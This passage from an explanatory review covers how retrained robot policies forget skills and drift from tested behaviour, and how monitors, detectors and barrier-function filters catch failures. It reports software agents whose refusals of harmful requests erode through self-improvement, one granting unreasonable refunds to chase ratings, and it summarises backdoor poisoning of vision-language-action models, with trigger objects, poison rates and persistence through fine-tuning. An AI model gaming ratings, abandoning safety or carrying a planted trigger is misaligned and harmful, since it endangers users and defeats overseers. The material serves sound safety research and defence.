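The average has risen by 26 points, but cup failures have increased fivefold, from 2% to 10%. Forgetting can be measured directly by comparing success on the old task before and after training, which here gives a loss of 8 points. However, a policy that succeeds only 10% of the time can't lose more than 10 points, so a weak policy may appear to forget less than a strong one. The loss should therefore be reported with the starting score.

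Some experiments also measure how quickly a lost skill returns after retraining on a few old examples. A quick recovery can show that training disturbed the skill without erasing what the model had learned about it. The robot still performs worse for its owner, though, until someone retrains and retests it.

### Reinforcement learning as a remedy

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than copying new demonstrations, because it can start from movements that the policy already makes and strengthen those that work. A new demonstrator may do the whole task in an unfamiliar style, which could require larger changes to the weights. Many reinforcement methods also penalise the policy for moving away from an earlier one. In the form that Amin and colleagues give, training maximises

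expected reward − β × difference from the reference policy

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a small β lets it change more.

The penalty measures this difference only in situations that occur in training. If every training run involves tea, the new policy can stay close to the old one when carrying a mug but still differ when carrying a cup. To prevent this, the maker would have to include cup scenes when calculating the penalty. It could do so without new demonstrations by feeding the recorded cup images to both policies and penalising any difference in their commands.

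The penalty would also preserve the old policy's faults. If π₁ sometimes crushes a cup lying on its side, a strong penalty makes training less likely to correct this. The maker can drop the penalty for those scenes, but only if it knows about the fault.

### Success is only part of the skill

The scores for Sirius and RECAP don't measure whether retraining made the arm strike harder, brake more abruptly or pass closer to people. They come closest to measuring safety in the espresso task, where a spill counts as a failure, and in Amin and colleagues' assessment of a box, where they count damage.

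The kitchen robot's range sensor and motor controller enforce their limits whichever policy is installed, but the robot may have learned gentle braking from demonstrations, and retraining could weaken it. After a week of training that rewards speed, the robot could still put every cup on the shelf but stop twice as sharply. Its success rate would be unchanged, so the maker also has to compare the two policies' recorded peak acceleration.

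## How behaviour moves outside what was tested

A robot that brakes more sharply after retraining, while still putting every cup on the shelf, has undergone behavioural drift. The term covers any change in what the robot does, through retraining or changed conditions, that takes it outside the validated subset. Nobody has to intend the change, and several changes can happen at once. Some routes to drift have much better evidence behind them than others:

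| Route | In the kitchen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users extend the task in small steps | Empty cups gradually become full ones | Inferred |
| Missed errors enter the training data | A near miss counts as a good run | Inferred for robots; software agents show a related effect |
| Corrections cluster on common failures | Many takeovers for bad grips, hardly any for hands in the way | Inferred |
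| The home or its users change | A new worktop, a knocked camera | Measured, mostly in simulation |
| The robot's body changes | A worn brake | Partly measured, in simulation |
| Someone plants bad demonstrations | One object on the table sets off a different task | Measured in simulation and in small tests on real robots |

### Fourteen small changes

The owner in the kitchen example went straight from empty cups to hot tea, which a maker could easily notice, but a slower change is harder to catch. Suppose customers complain that the robot refuses cups with a little water left in them, and the maker responds by raising the 50-gram weight limit by 20% at each weekly update. Engineers compare each version with the previous one and find almost no difference. After 14 updates the limit is about 640 grams, high enough for the robot to lift a full mug.

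None of those comparisons would reveal the new hazard, because 20% more weight hardly affects how the arm moves. The maker would do better to compare each version with the values in the original hazard analysis. A rule that required a new analysis once any limit had moved by 50% would have applied at the third update.

Owners can extend the task without help from the maker. One might teach the robot to carry a cup with a spoon in it, then a little cold water, then a mouthful of coffee. Each success makes the next step seem reasonable, but carrying cold water safely is no evidence that the robot won't scald someone with coffee. Nguyen and colleagues list changing tasks and user needs among the reasons a robot's training goes out of date. That makes gradual extension plausible, but they don't report how often owners do it or how far they go.

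### Mistakes that look like good runs

If an operator misses an error, it stays in the data among the robot's uncorrected actions, which many training methods treat as acceptable. A policy that copied the data exactly would repeat the error about as often as before, or less often if the operator had caught some cases. The error becomes more common if the maker's method for choosing good runs happens to favour runs that contain it.

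Suppose the robot takes a shortcut close to someone's head in 1% of runs, and the shortcut saves time. The maker trains the next policy on the fastest 40% of runs, which include all the shortcuts, so shortcuts make up 2.5% of the training runs. If each new policy takes shortcuts as often as they appear in its training runs, they rise to 6.3% of runs after the second round and 15.6% after the third. To stop the increase, operators would have to remove more than 60% of the shortcuts before each round of training. If they removed half, shortcuts would still become about 25% more common with every round.

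This calculation is deliberately simple. RECAP, for example, also trains on the actions it labels as bad and keeps recordings from earlier rounds, which should slow the increase.

### A danger hidden by a better average

Operators correct the failures they see, so most corrections address common failures. Suppose a group of kitchen robots makes 1,000 runs a week, and a person's hand enters the arm's path in ten of them. The current policy fails to complete the task in 10% of all runs and fails to yield to the hand in 1% of the runs where one appears.

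These robots fail the task 100 times a week but fail to yield to a hand only once every ten weeks on average. Even if operators corrected every failure, they would record about 1,000 corrections for failed tasks for each correction for failing to yield. The next policy would therefore train mostly on corrections to grasping. If it also learns to hesitate less, there may be too few examples of yielding to keep it stopping for hands.

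Suppose retraining has the following effect:

| In 1,000 weekly runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 900 | 940 |
| Runs with a hand in the path | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of not yielding to the hand | 1% | 10% |
| Expected hazardous events | 0.1 | 1 |

Task success has risen by four percentage points, while hazardous events have become ten times as common. At 20 runs a day each, about seven robots make 1,000 runs a week. In a thousand homes, hazardous events would rise from 14 a week to 140.

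The success rate can't show this because hands appear in only 1% of runs. Even if the robot never yielded, success would fall by at most one percentage point. It might not fall at all, since a robot that pushes past a hand may still put the cup on the shelf.

Counting hazardous events is better, but a week's count is too small to rely on. The new policy has a 35% chance of getting through a week's ten encounters with a hand without a failure. A maker who stages the encounters with a dummy hand needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At one minute per run, that takes about half an hour, while the same number of encounters would take almost three weeks in ordinary use.

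The numbers are invented, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of the same pattern, in which an update may improve overall performance while removing a rarely used behaviour that is critical for safety. To support their claim that the risks of self-improvement are "not merely theoretical", they cite a study of software agents rather than an accident with a robot. In RECAP's box assembly, one measure improved on a real robot while another got worse, though the one that got worse was speed, not safety.

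### Changes in the room and in the robot

Even without retraining, a robot can end up behaving in ways that were not tested. The evidence is strongest for this route because researchers can change one condition in simulation while keeping the policy fixed. LIBERO-Plus did this, and success rates fell sharply. A home could change in a similar way when someone moves the robot's charging station, or when the robot has a new user, such as a visiting grandparent who takes longer to grasp the mug than the owner did.

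In a home, it can be hard to tell which change caused a failure. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have an outdated estimate of the cup's position, its grip may not suit the cup, or it may have moved too late. The record of the missed grasp doesn't show which of these was the cause.

Misdiagnosing a fault in one home can cause errors in others. Suppose a loose camera in one kitchen makes every cup appear two centimetres too far to the right. The operator keeps taking over and moving the gripper to the left. If the maker trains the shared policy on those takeovers instead of tightening the camera, the policy may learn to reach too far left in homes where the camera is fine.

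Unlike software, a robot's joints and brakes wear. Suppose wear doubles the kitchen robot's stopping time from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. By the separation formula used earlier, the robot now has to keep about 1.3 metres from people instead of 0.93. Its one-metre limit is therefore too short, even though the policy, the room and the task have not changed since the maker approved it.

Nguyen and colleagues note that such changes can also undermine later safety checks. A maker may test an update in a simulator whose model of the robot's body still has the old stopping time. The simulated arm will then stop before it reaches someone, but the real one may not. Running more simulations won't help until the maker measures the brake again.

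The evidence for this route is mostly indirect. LIBERO-MOR introduced errors in hand position similar to those a drifting joint sensor might cause, but only in simulation, and it measured success rather than injuries or near misses. Nguyen and colleagues suggest allowing only small updates after a repair such as a new gripper, then larger ones as the robot gains experience with the repaired hardware. They offer this as a principle and report no test of it.

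### Software agents that became less safe

The most detailed evidence that repeated self-improvement can make a system less safe comes from software. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that use large language models to carry out tasks such as writing code or answering customers. They use "misevolution" to mean unintended harmful changes that occur when an agent improves itself. Their experiments covered changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow, which is the sequence of steps it follows.

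Every model tested became less safe after training on tasks it had generated itself. In the two models tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually, even though the generated data contained nothing openly harmful.

A coding agent spent three rounds solving software problems and storing lessons from its attempts in memory, while its weights stayed the same. The share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

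In each of 25 test cases, an agent could create a small program for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. Across eight language models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases, either because the program was flawed or because they used a sound program carelessly.

An optimisation program spent 20 rounds changing an agent's workflow to improve its coding scores. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow produced three answers and combined them in a final step that tended to favour the most detailed one, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

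In one experiment, a simulated customer-service agent learned from its conversations for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs show that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then began to associate refunds with good ratings. This is a plausible explanation for the collapse, though its size is uncertain because each test had only ten queries.

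In other memory tests, the researchers wrote the past experiences themselves. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models of 2025 then chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. They never did so when the memory was empty. This shows that misleading memories can change an agent's behaviour, but the tests did not measure how often an agent would collect such memories in normal use.

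Simple remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%.

None of these agents controlled a robot, and refusing to write malicious code is very different from stopping for a person's hand, so the percentages don't measure how often a retrained arm would hit someone. The experiments are more useful to robotics as evidence about causes. In several of them, people or programs rewarded success at a task without separately protecting safety, and a robot maker might do the same when selecting fast runs.

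The memory results matter most for robots that store lessons between retrainings. If the kitchen robot keeps a record of high ratings and the owner praises it for serving tea quickly, it could rush the next handover. A test after each weekly retraining would come too late, so the maker would also have to test changes to the memory or stop the memory from affecting speed near people.

### Planting a hidden response

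A person can also make a robot's behaviour drift deliberately. In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes a policy behave normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as an object or a word. The attacker can do this by adding poisoned demonstrations, in which the trigger is present and the robot does what the attacker wants. Behaviour cloning learns this response like any other, because copying all the demonstrations gives the lowest loss.

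Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The statistical bounds described earlier apply only to conditions like those tested, so even 30,000 clean runs can't show how the robot will behave around an object that was absent from all of them. A policy can also link an object to a behaviour by accident. If a yellow cloth was always on the table when the owner taught the robot to carry tea, the policy may treat the cloth as part of the task.

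*BadVLA* (2025) describes an early attack on VLAs in which the attacker must control the training process as well as the data. On four groups of simulated tasks, the altered policies completed 93% to 100% of runs without the trigger but no more than 5% with it. The paper's own measure of the attack's effectiveness, which also takes normal performance into account, averaged 96% to 98%. The trigger made the robot wander off course and fail, but the attacker couldn't choose what it did instead.

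An attacker with access only to the data can be more precise. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, poisoned 10% of the demonstrations used to train two VLAs in simulation. They wanted the robot to ignore its instruction when a box with a toxic-substance label appeared, and instead pick up the box and put it on the right of the work surface.

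One model, π0, did this in 97.0% of triggered runs on average. The other, OpenVLA, did so in 58.4%, and tried but didn't finish in roughly another 37%. Without the box, the poisoned policies' success rates were never more than 0.3 percentage points below those of unpoisoned ones. The two models differ too much for 97% to be treated as typical. But OpenVLA still failed at its proper task in nearly every triggered run, so the owner has little reason to be reassured by its lower figure.

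Later work has used less poisoned data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) studies attacks that poison 1% of the data, which in one simulated set of tasks meant replacing five of 500 demonstrations. The kitchen robot's maker also collects 500 recordings a week. The owner's twenty tea lessons would make up 4% of them, so one household could supply four times the share poisoned in that study.

*!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) examines trigger-word attacks on a real robot and warns that a single contributor could poison a dataset that many developers share. A robot maker that uses such a dataset could introduce a backdoor into its robots even if everyone in its customers' homes is honest.

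More training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *BadVLA*, training the backdoored policies further on new tasks raised normal performance on those tasks to high levels, but the attack remained 91% to 98% effective on average. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) also covers backdoors meant to persist through later fine-tuning. A maker that starts every round of training from the same pretrained weights would reintroduce any backdoor in those weights each time.

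### Controlling who teaches the robot

A maker can make poisoning harder by checking who teachers are before accepting their recordings. The robot could require its owner or operator to log in, and it could digitally sign each recording. The login would keep out strangers, and the signature would reveal any later changes to the file. These measures wouldn't stop a dishonest operator or someone using an operator's stolen login.

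Data provenance is a record of where each demonstration came from and which policies have used it. If the maker discovers that one account has supplied poisoned demonstrations, it can use this record to find every affected policy, remove the account's data and retrain from weights saved before that data was used. Without the record, it may have to discard months of work. But the maker's own records can't show what data was used to train a pretrained model downloaded from someone else.

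The maker can also limit how much any account contributes to the shared policy. If each household could supply only one of the week's 500 recordings, an attacker would need five accounts to supply 1% of them. But the maker would then use only one of the owner's twenty tea lessons. Such a limit makes more sense for a policy that goes to every home than for a module used only in hers.

Screening means checking the recordings before training. A person should be able to spot the poisoned demonstrations used by Zhou and colleagues fairly easily, because the robot moves a different object from the one named in the instruction. Watching all 500 of the kitchen robot's recordings at normal speed would take less than three hours. If five of them were poisoned, reviewers who watched a random 50 would have only a 41% chance of seeing at least one. A full review becomes impractical for a large fleet,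 since a thousand robots each making 20 recordings a day would produce almost 800 hours of video a week.

Some poisoned recordings would be harder to spot. DropVLA, another published attack, changes a small part of the robot's behaviour, making the gripper open when the trigger appears. A reviewer could mistake this opening for a clumsy release. The maker could run a program to flag unusual gripper movements, but it would also flag honest mistakes and useful recoveries, so a person would still have to decide which recordings to keep.

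These measures follow from how the attacks work, but it is hard to say how much they would reduce the risk, because the published attack rates come from experiments in which the poisoned data was already in the training set. Robotics researchers have also given cybersecurity less attention than physical safety, according to Sárosi's review.

### Detecting a trigger

If poisoned data gets through, a maker can try to detect the backdoor when it becomes active. *TMT* (2026) presents a detector that learns what normally happens inside a policy's network. It scores how unusual the network's inputs look and how unusually the signals change from layer to layer, and raises an alarm if either score is too high. It needs examples of normal runs, but no description of the trigger.

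The researchers tested it against three attacks in simulation. In one version of the test, they fitted the detector to normal runs of three tasks and tested it on seven others. In the other version, it had normal runs from all the tasks:

| Attack | Caught on unfamiliar tasks | False alarms | Caught on familiar tasks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 83.4% | 8.6% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
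| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.3% |

On unfamiliar tasks, most of the ten other detectors did far worse. The next-highest detection rate was 26% for DropVLA and 43% for the attack by Zhou and colleagues. The detector that reached 43% also raised false alarms in 43% of normal runs, so it did no better than chance. Many of these detectors look for disrupted movement, but a robot pursuing an attacker's goal can move smoothly.

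The new detector's results are good by comparison, but not good enough to rely on. A false-alarm rate of 8.6% would mean 86 false alarms in 1,000 normal runs. If one further run contained a real attack, any given alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. The detector would also miss about one attack in six.

The detector also performs best only after a confirmed attack on a familiar task, which it uses to choose the layers to watch for its second score. The first score alone caught only 15.2% of DropVLA attacks on unfamiliar tasks, so a maker facing its first attack should expect less protection than the table shows.

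Detection may also come too late. For DropVLA on unfamiliar tasks, the first alarm came an average of 5.7 policy queries after the trigger appeared. If the kitchen robot made eight movements per query, at ten a second, that delay would be about 4.5 seconds, and the gripper could have dropped the mug by then.

In tests on a real arm, with 30 runs of each of two unfamiliar tasks, the detector also caught every attack and raised no false alarms. But a much simpler method did equally well, so the tasks may have been easy. The tests also covered only the attack by Zhou and colleagues, not a sudden release of the gripper.

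*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor. The maker trains a copy of the policy to respond to a scene containing the trigger with the commands the original gives in the matching scene without it. In simulation, success on the proper task with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, while success without the trigger changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points. The researchers call the result preliminary. The method needs scenes that contain the trigger, so a maker can use it only after identifying the trigger.

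Another option is to hide the trigger from the policy. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) uses clean demonstrations to learn which parts of an image matter for the task. If something suspicious appears elsewhere, the defence alters that part of the image before the policy receives it. This could work well for a strange object beside a factory arm, but it wouldn't help if the trigger was one of the task's own objects, such as the mug. In a kitchen, it could also hide a child's hand from the policy, because none of the clean demonstrations had a hand in that part of the image.

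## Monitors and filters that act while the robot runs

Tests before release can miss a backdoor, a shortcut past someone's head or a brake that later wears out. The maker therefore also needs safeguards that act during a run. Three kinds do different jobs:

| Safeguard | What it does | In the kitchen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Raises an alarm when a situation is unfamiliar or the run seems likely to fail | Notices that the gripper has closed beside a cup | The alarm comes late or not at all |
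| Safety filter | Changes or blocks a command that would break a stated condition | Slows the arm as it nears a person | The condition leaves out the real hazard |
| Backup controller | Takes over from the policy with a simple routine that the maker has verified | Stops the arm and holds the mug level | It takes over too late |

### Scoring a run while it happens

Most monitors calculate a failure score at every step, which should rise when a run is going wrong. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) calculates its score from the hidden states of a vision-language-action model (VLA), the numbers inside the network just before it turns them into a movement. In one version, a second, small network converts the hidden states at each step into a value between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total of these values. Training this network requires only a success or failure label for each whole run,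 and using it adds less than a millisecond to each of the policy's calculations.

The researchers tested the failure detector on a real arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, and recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They trained it on ten tasks and held out the other three. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so guessing would give 50%. The detector reached 87% on new runs of the training tasks but only 64% on the held-out tasks. The best competing method reached 60% on the held-out tasks, and results varied by about five or six points with the choice of tasks, so the detector's lead is uncertain. The detector might be little help with tasks a robot learns after the detector is trained, such as a kitchen robot learning to carry tea.

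A robot's maker may have few failed runs to learn from and can't list every way of failing in advance. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs. Their best failure score comes from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. The score is the size of that noise, which tends to be unusually large when the observation is unfamiliar.

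Xu and colleagues tested several scores for detecting failures on four simulated tasks and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. No single score was best in every setting, so a robot maker who had to choose one beforehand would probably get worse results.

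If the monitor flagged 76% of failing runs and passed 76% of successful ones, and 100 of 1,000 kitchen runs were going to fail, it would catch 76 failures and raise 216 false alarms. It might also overlook important details of an object such as a mug. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

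Sentinel, which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks whether a robot's policy keeps changing its plan. At each step, it samples many possible movement sequences and compares them with the previous step's samples over the period both cover. A vision-language model also watches for failures. Xu and colleagues re-tested only the plan comparison, using 256 samples per step. It was the most accurate method in 4 of 16 simulated comparisons, but it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for their own best method. They left it out of their real-robot tests because it was too slow.

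How useful this score is also depends on the policy. *SAFE* reports that, with ten samples per step, the score's ROC-AUC on unfamiliar simulated tasks was 85% for one VLA and 48% for another, slightly worse than guessing.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

In simulation, the plan comparison usually raised its alarm only after an average successful run would have finished. Xu and colleagues' best score usually raised the alarm before then. But raising it before then is a weak standard for safety, because an alarm at second 19 of a 20-second run would meet it even if the tea had spilled at second 12.

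For *SAFE*, a person watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. The detector sometimes raised the alarm before that point. With one VLA in simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, perhaps because some starting positions were hard for that policy. Such early warnings would give an operator time to prevent an accident.

Other alarms came only once the failure was visible. In one example on the real arm, the detector reacted after an object had slipped out of the gripper. This is soon enough for an empty plastic cup, because the robot can stop and pick it up, but a mug that slips from a height of 80 centimetres hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, so the alarm may come too late to prevent it from breaking.

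These detectors also learn from task-success labels, so a low score is weak evidence that nobody was in danger. The same is true of a low risk score in ThriftyDAgger.

### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

The maker still has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from successful runs that the detector did not train on. In its simplest form, the maker records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and uses the fifth highest of these as the threshold. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. At 20 runs a day, the owner would get about one false alarm a day.

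The calculation works for any distribution of scores, provided the runs are exchangeable, which means that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. For a target false-alarm rate α, the maker needs at least 1/α − 1 successful runs, which is 19 for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate.

*SAFE* and FAIL-Detect let the threshold vary during the run, because a score that is normal during a grasp may be worrying while the arm is carrying something. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin. If the new runs resemble the calibration runs, at most a share α of successful new runs should ever cross the threshold.

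This limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that gave every run the same score would never raise a false alarm or catch a failure. Reducing α raises the threshold, which lets more failures through. The maker therefore has to measure the detection rate separately, on runs that fail.

Even the limit on false alarms was often exceeded in practice. *SAFE* set its thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on unfamiliar ones. The false-alarm rate was higher than the chosen α in three of its five combinations of policy and test. These included the combination in which the detector flagged 40% of failures after the first step, so those early warnings came with more false alarms than intended.

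### When the room no longer matches

When Xu and colleagues moved a simulated camera by 10 centimetres during some runs, thresholds set from ordinary runs still worked well. On the real robot, they began some towel runs with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it. In the spill task, they used a green towel, although the training data contained only white and grey ones. Some detectors using thresholds from ordinary runs then flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones.

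They suggest that many of those successes were slow or jerky enough to deserve an alarm. They also tried setting thresholds from successful runs in the changed conditions. A maker can do this for a new towel colour it knows about, but not for a glossy worktop an owner installs later.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare the *SAFE* detector for such changes. They deliberately added clutter and reworded instructions, ran the policy again and used these runs in both training and calibration. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over nine thresholds:

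| Policy and setting | Alarm on every run | *SAFE* | With changed runs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The added runs helped in every setting. But on the real arm with π0, the detector's F1 was still well below the 0.73 scored by a rule that raises an alarm on every run. That rule would be useless in practice, since the robot would never finish a task. It scores that high only because about 58% of those runs failed, so most of its alarms were correct. A bad monitor can therefore have a respectable F1, and the improved detector was still missing many failures or raising many false alarms.

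Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes it hasn't seen. They also had little data from the real arm. For π0, they had 23 successful runs for calibration, so the simple rule above couldn't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 4%.

### What retraining does to the threshold

All three studies kept the policy fixed, so they didn't measure what happens after retraining. There is good reason to expect the calibration to fail, because the *SAFE* detector computes its score from numbers inside the policy, and retraining changes those numbers. The same camera image can therefore produce a different score, even if the robot makes the same movement.

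A threshold that suits π₁ may be too low or too high for π₂. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and successful runs of π₁ rarely exceed it. If successful runs of π₂ usually reach 0.7, the monitor will raise constant alarms, and the operator may start to ignore them. If failed runs of π₂ reach only 0.5, the monitor will miss them. Missed failures are more dangerous because the lack of alarms looks like evidence that the new policy is better.

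A monitor that uses only camera images and joint positions avoids part of this problem, but π₂ may move the robot differently and into other situations. Its runs are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Both problems can affect FAIL-Detect, because it uses image features that the policy learned during training.

After each retraining, the maker therefore has to run π₂, collect new successes and reset the threshold. The *SAFE* network typically trains in under a minute, but 99 successful runs of a minute each take more than an hour and a half of robot time. The maker also needs failed runs to check the detection rate. For the tea task, these should use cold water and a dummy.

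### Limiting the command itself

A safety filter doesn't have to predict failure. It applies a rule to each command before it reaches the motors. One common way to write such a rule is a control barrier function, *h*, which is zero or positive in the states that count as safe and negative elsewhere. The filter allows a command only if

rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a positive number. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As the robot approaches the edge of the safe set, *h* may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

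For example, let *h* be the distance to a person minus 0.3 metres, and let γ be 1 per second. At a distance of 0.5 metres, *h* is 0.2. If the person is standing still, approaching at speed *v* makes *h* fall at rate *v*, so the rule becomes

−*v* ≥ −1 × 0.2, or *v* ≤ 0.2 metres per second

If the policy commands 0.4 metres per second, the filter cuts this to 0.2. The limit depends on the distance:

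| Distance to the person | *h* | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.7 | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0.05 | 0.05 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0 |

The kitchen robot's separate limit of 0.25 metres per second would also apply. An arm that starts half a metre away and always moves as fast as the filter permits would be 37 centimetres away after one second and 31 centimetres away after three. In theory, it would never come closer than 30 centimetres. Doubling γ would allow 0.4 metres per second at half a metre, so the arm would slow down later and more sharply.

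In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) describe the filter as a small optimisation problem solved at each step. It finds the command closest to the policy's among those that satisfy the rule. If the policy commands 0.4 metres per second towards the person and 0.1 sideways, the filter reduces only the approach speed. The robot can keep working, whereas an emergency stop would end the run.

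A filter acts on whatever policy is installed, so it can still enforce its condition after retraining. Including the same condition in the training objective gives weaker protection. Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) did this for a simulated racing car and drone in *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*. The car's collision rate fell from 0.58 to 0.49 with eight obstacles and from 1.00 to 0.80 with sixteen, while the drone's fell from 0.61 to 0.31. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a runtime safeguard.

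Filtering can make the policy's later decisions worse. If the filter slows the arm from 0.4 to 0.2 metres per second, the next camera image may differ from anything in the recordings. The policy may then make a mistake that doesn't break the distance rule, such as releasing the cup early. The maker therefore has to test the policy and filter together.

### Learning the boundary from safe demonstrations

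A distance rule is easy to write, but other boundaries are harder. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, proposed learning *h* from an expert's recordings. Their method has four steps:

1. **Mark the demonstrated region.** Draw a small ball around each state in the expert's recordings. Together, the balls form the region in which *h* may be positive.
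2. **Surround it with a layer marked unsafe.** A program samples states in this layer, so nobody has to demonstrate anything dangerous.
3. **Fit the function.** Make *h* positive at the expert's states and negative in the surrounding layer, and require the expert's recorded commands to satisfy the barrier rule.
4. **Check the gaps between samples.** Limit how quickly *h* can change, so that values at the samples say something about the states between them.

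The last step determines how much data the guarantee needs. Suppose *h* can change by at most 1 for each metre of movement, and every sample in the unsafe layer has a value of −0.05 or lower. Then *h* is negative everywhere less than 5 centimetres from a sample, so the samples must be close enough together that every point in the layer is within that distance of one.

At about ten samples per metre along each axis, covering a one-metre cube takes about 1,000 samples, and covering a six-dimensional space of the same width takes about a million. The positions and speeds of a seven-jointed arm have fourteen dimensions, which would take about 100 trillion. The method needs to cover only a layer around the demonstrations, but the number of samples still grows rapidly with the number of dimensions.

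The expert's recordings must also be dense. The guarantee requires small balls, and with only the owner's twenty tea lessons, these would form narrow tubes around her paths. The method treats even harmless positions outside the tubes as unsafe. Robey and colleagues add that the requirements can conflict, because *h* has to fall from positive to negative over a short distance without changing too quickly.

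Their guarantee also assumes that the designer knows exactly how the machine responds to commands, and that some permitted command always satisfies the rule. They checked every condition on a simple two-dimensional problem, then tested the method on two simulated drones that had to avoid each other. An arm holding a sloshing drink is much harder to model than either of these systems.

*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) allows for errors in the model of the machine and in the position estimated from sensors such as cameras. The method requires limits on both errors, and the filter must satisfy the rule for every possibility within those limits.

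In the earlier example, suppose the distance estimate of 0.5 metres could be wrong by 0.1 metres. The person may be only 0.4 metres away, so the filter must reduce the speed limit from 0.2 to 0.1 metres per second. If the arm may also move 10% faster than commanded, the highest safe command is about 0.09 metres per second. Poor sensors and models therefore make the robot slower, but the guarantee still holds if the error limits are correct.

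Lindemann and colleagues tested this approach with camera images in a driving simulator. Their theory assumes that each measurement contains enough information to determine the true state. A kitchen camera can't provide that information if a child is hidden behind the worktop.

### Inferring what the expert avoided

People sometimes can't easily state what a robot should avoid. Yang and Sibai give the example of tailgating, where a driver may know how close is too close without a formula for it. They use inverse constraint learning, which compares an expert's behaviour with that of a controller pursuing the same goal but ignoring safety. If the controller would carry tea straight over a laptop and the expert always carries it around the laptop, the space above the laptop is probably forbidden.

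Their method works in rounds:

1. **Run the simple controller with the current filter.** In the first round, the filter has learned nothing.
2. **Compare it with the expert.** A classifier learns to recognise states that the robot visits but the expert doesn't, and treats them as forbidden.
3. **Label new runs.** The classifier marks the states in fresh simulated runs as safe or unsafe.
4. **Train the barrier function on those labels.** The new filter then goes into the next round.

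The inference depends on the expert's reason for the detour. If the owner goes round the laptop only because she likes to stand by the window, the method will forbid a harmless route. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that such habits make the result too cautious. The method also needs recordings that cover the rest of the safe space well, a simulator, and a model of how the robot moves.

In four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, the filters did better than two earlier methods and about as well as filters trained with the correct safety labels. However, the demonstrators were programs that already used a correct barrier function, so their behaviour was probably more consistent than a person's would be. Yang and Sibai also note that a neural network trained as the barrier function is not guaranteed to be correct. A learned filter therefore needs testing, just as the policy does.

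### Keeping the policy near its recordings

Castañeda and colleagues use a barrier function to stop small errors from taking a robot away from its training data. According to Yang and Sibai, the method first trains a policy to copy the expert and give a probability to each possible action. At each recorded state, it then simulates actions to which the policy gives a low probability and labels the resulting states unsafe. The resulting in-distribution barrier function is positive near the demonstrations and negative at the states that unlikely actions lead to.

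For example, if the owner always moves the mug at about 12 centimetres per second, a command to move it at 50 would probably take the robot into a state marked unsafe. The filter would change the command before the arm reached that state. This could limit the accumulating errors of behaviour cloning without anyone having to list the dangers in the room.

But like most robot-gated takeovers, this filter treats familiar states as safe, including the handover. It could also block the right response when a toddler runs up, which may be a quick movement that the owner never demonstrated. An in-distribution filter helps keep the policy where it has training data, but a separate rule still has to protect people.

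### What the distance rule leaves out

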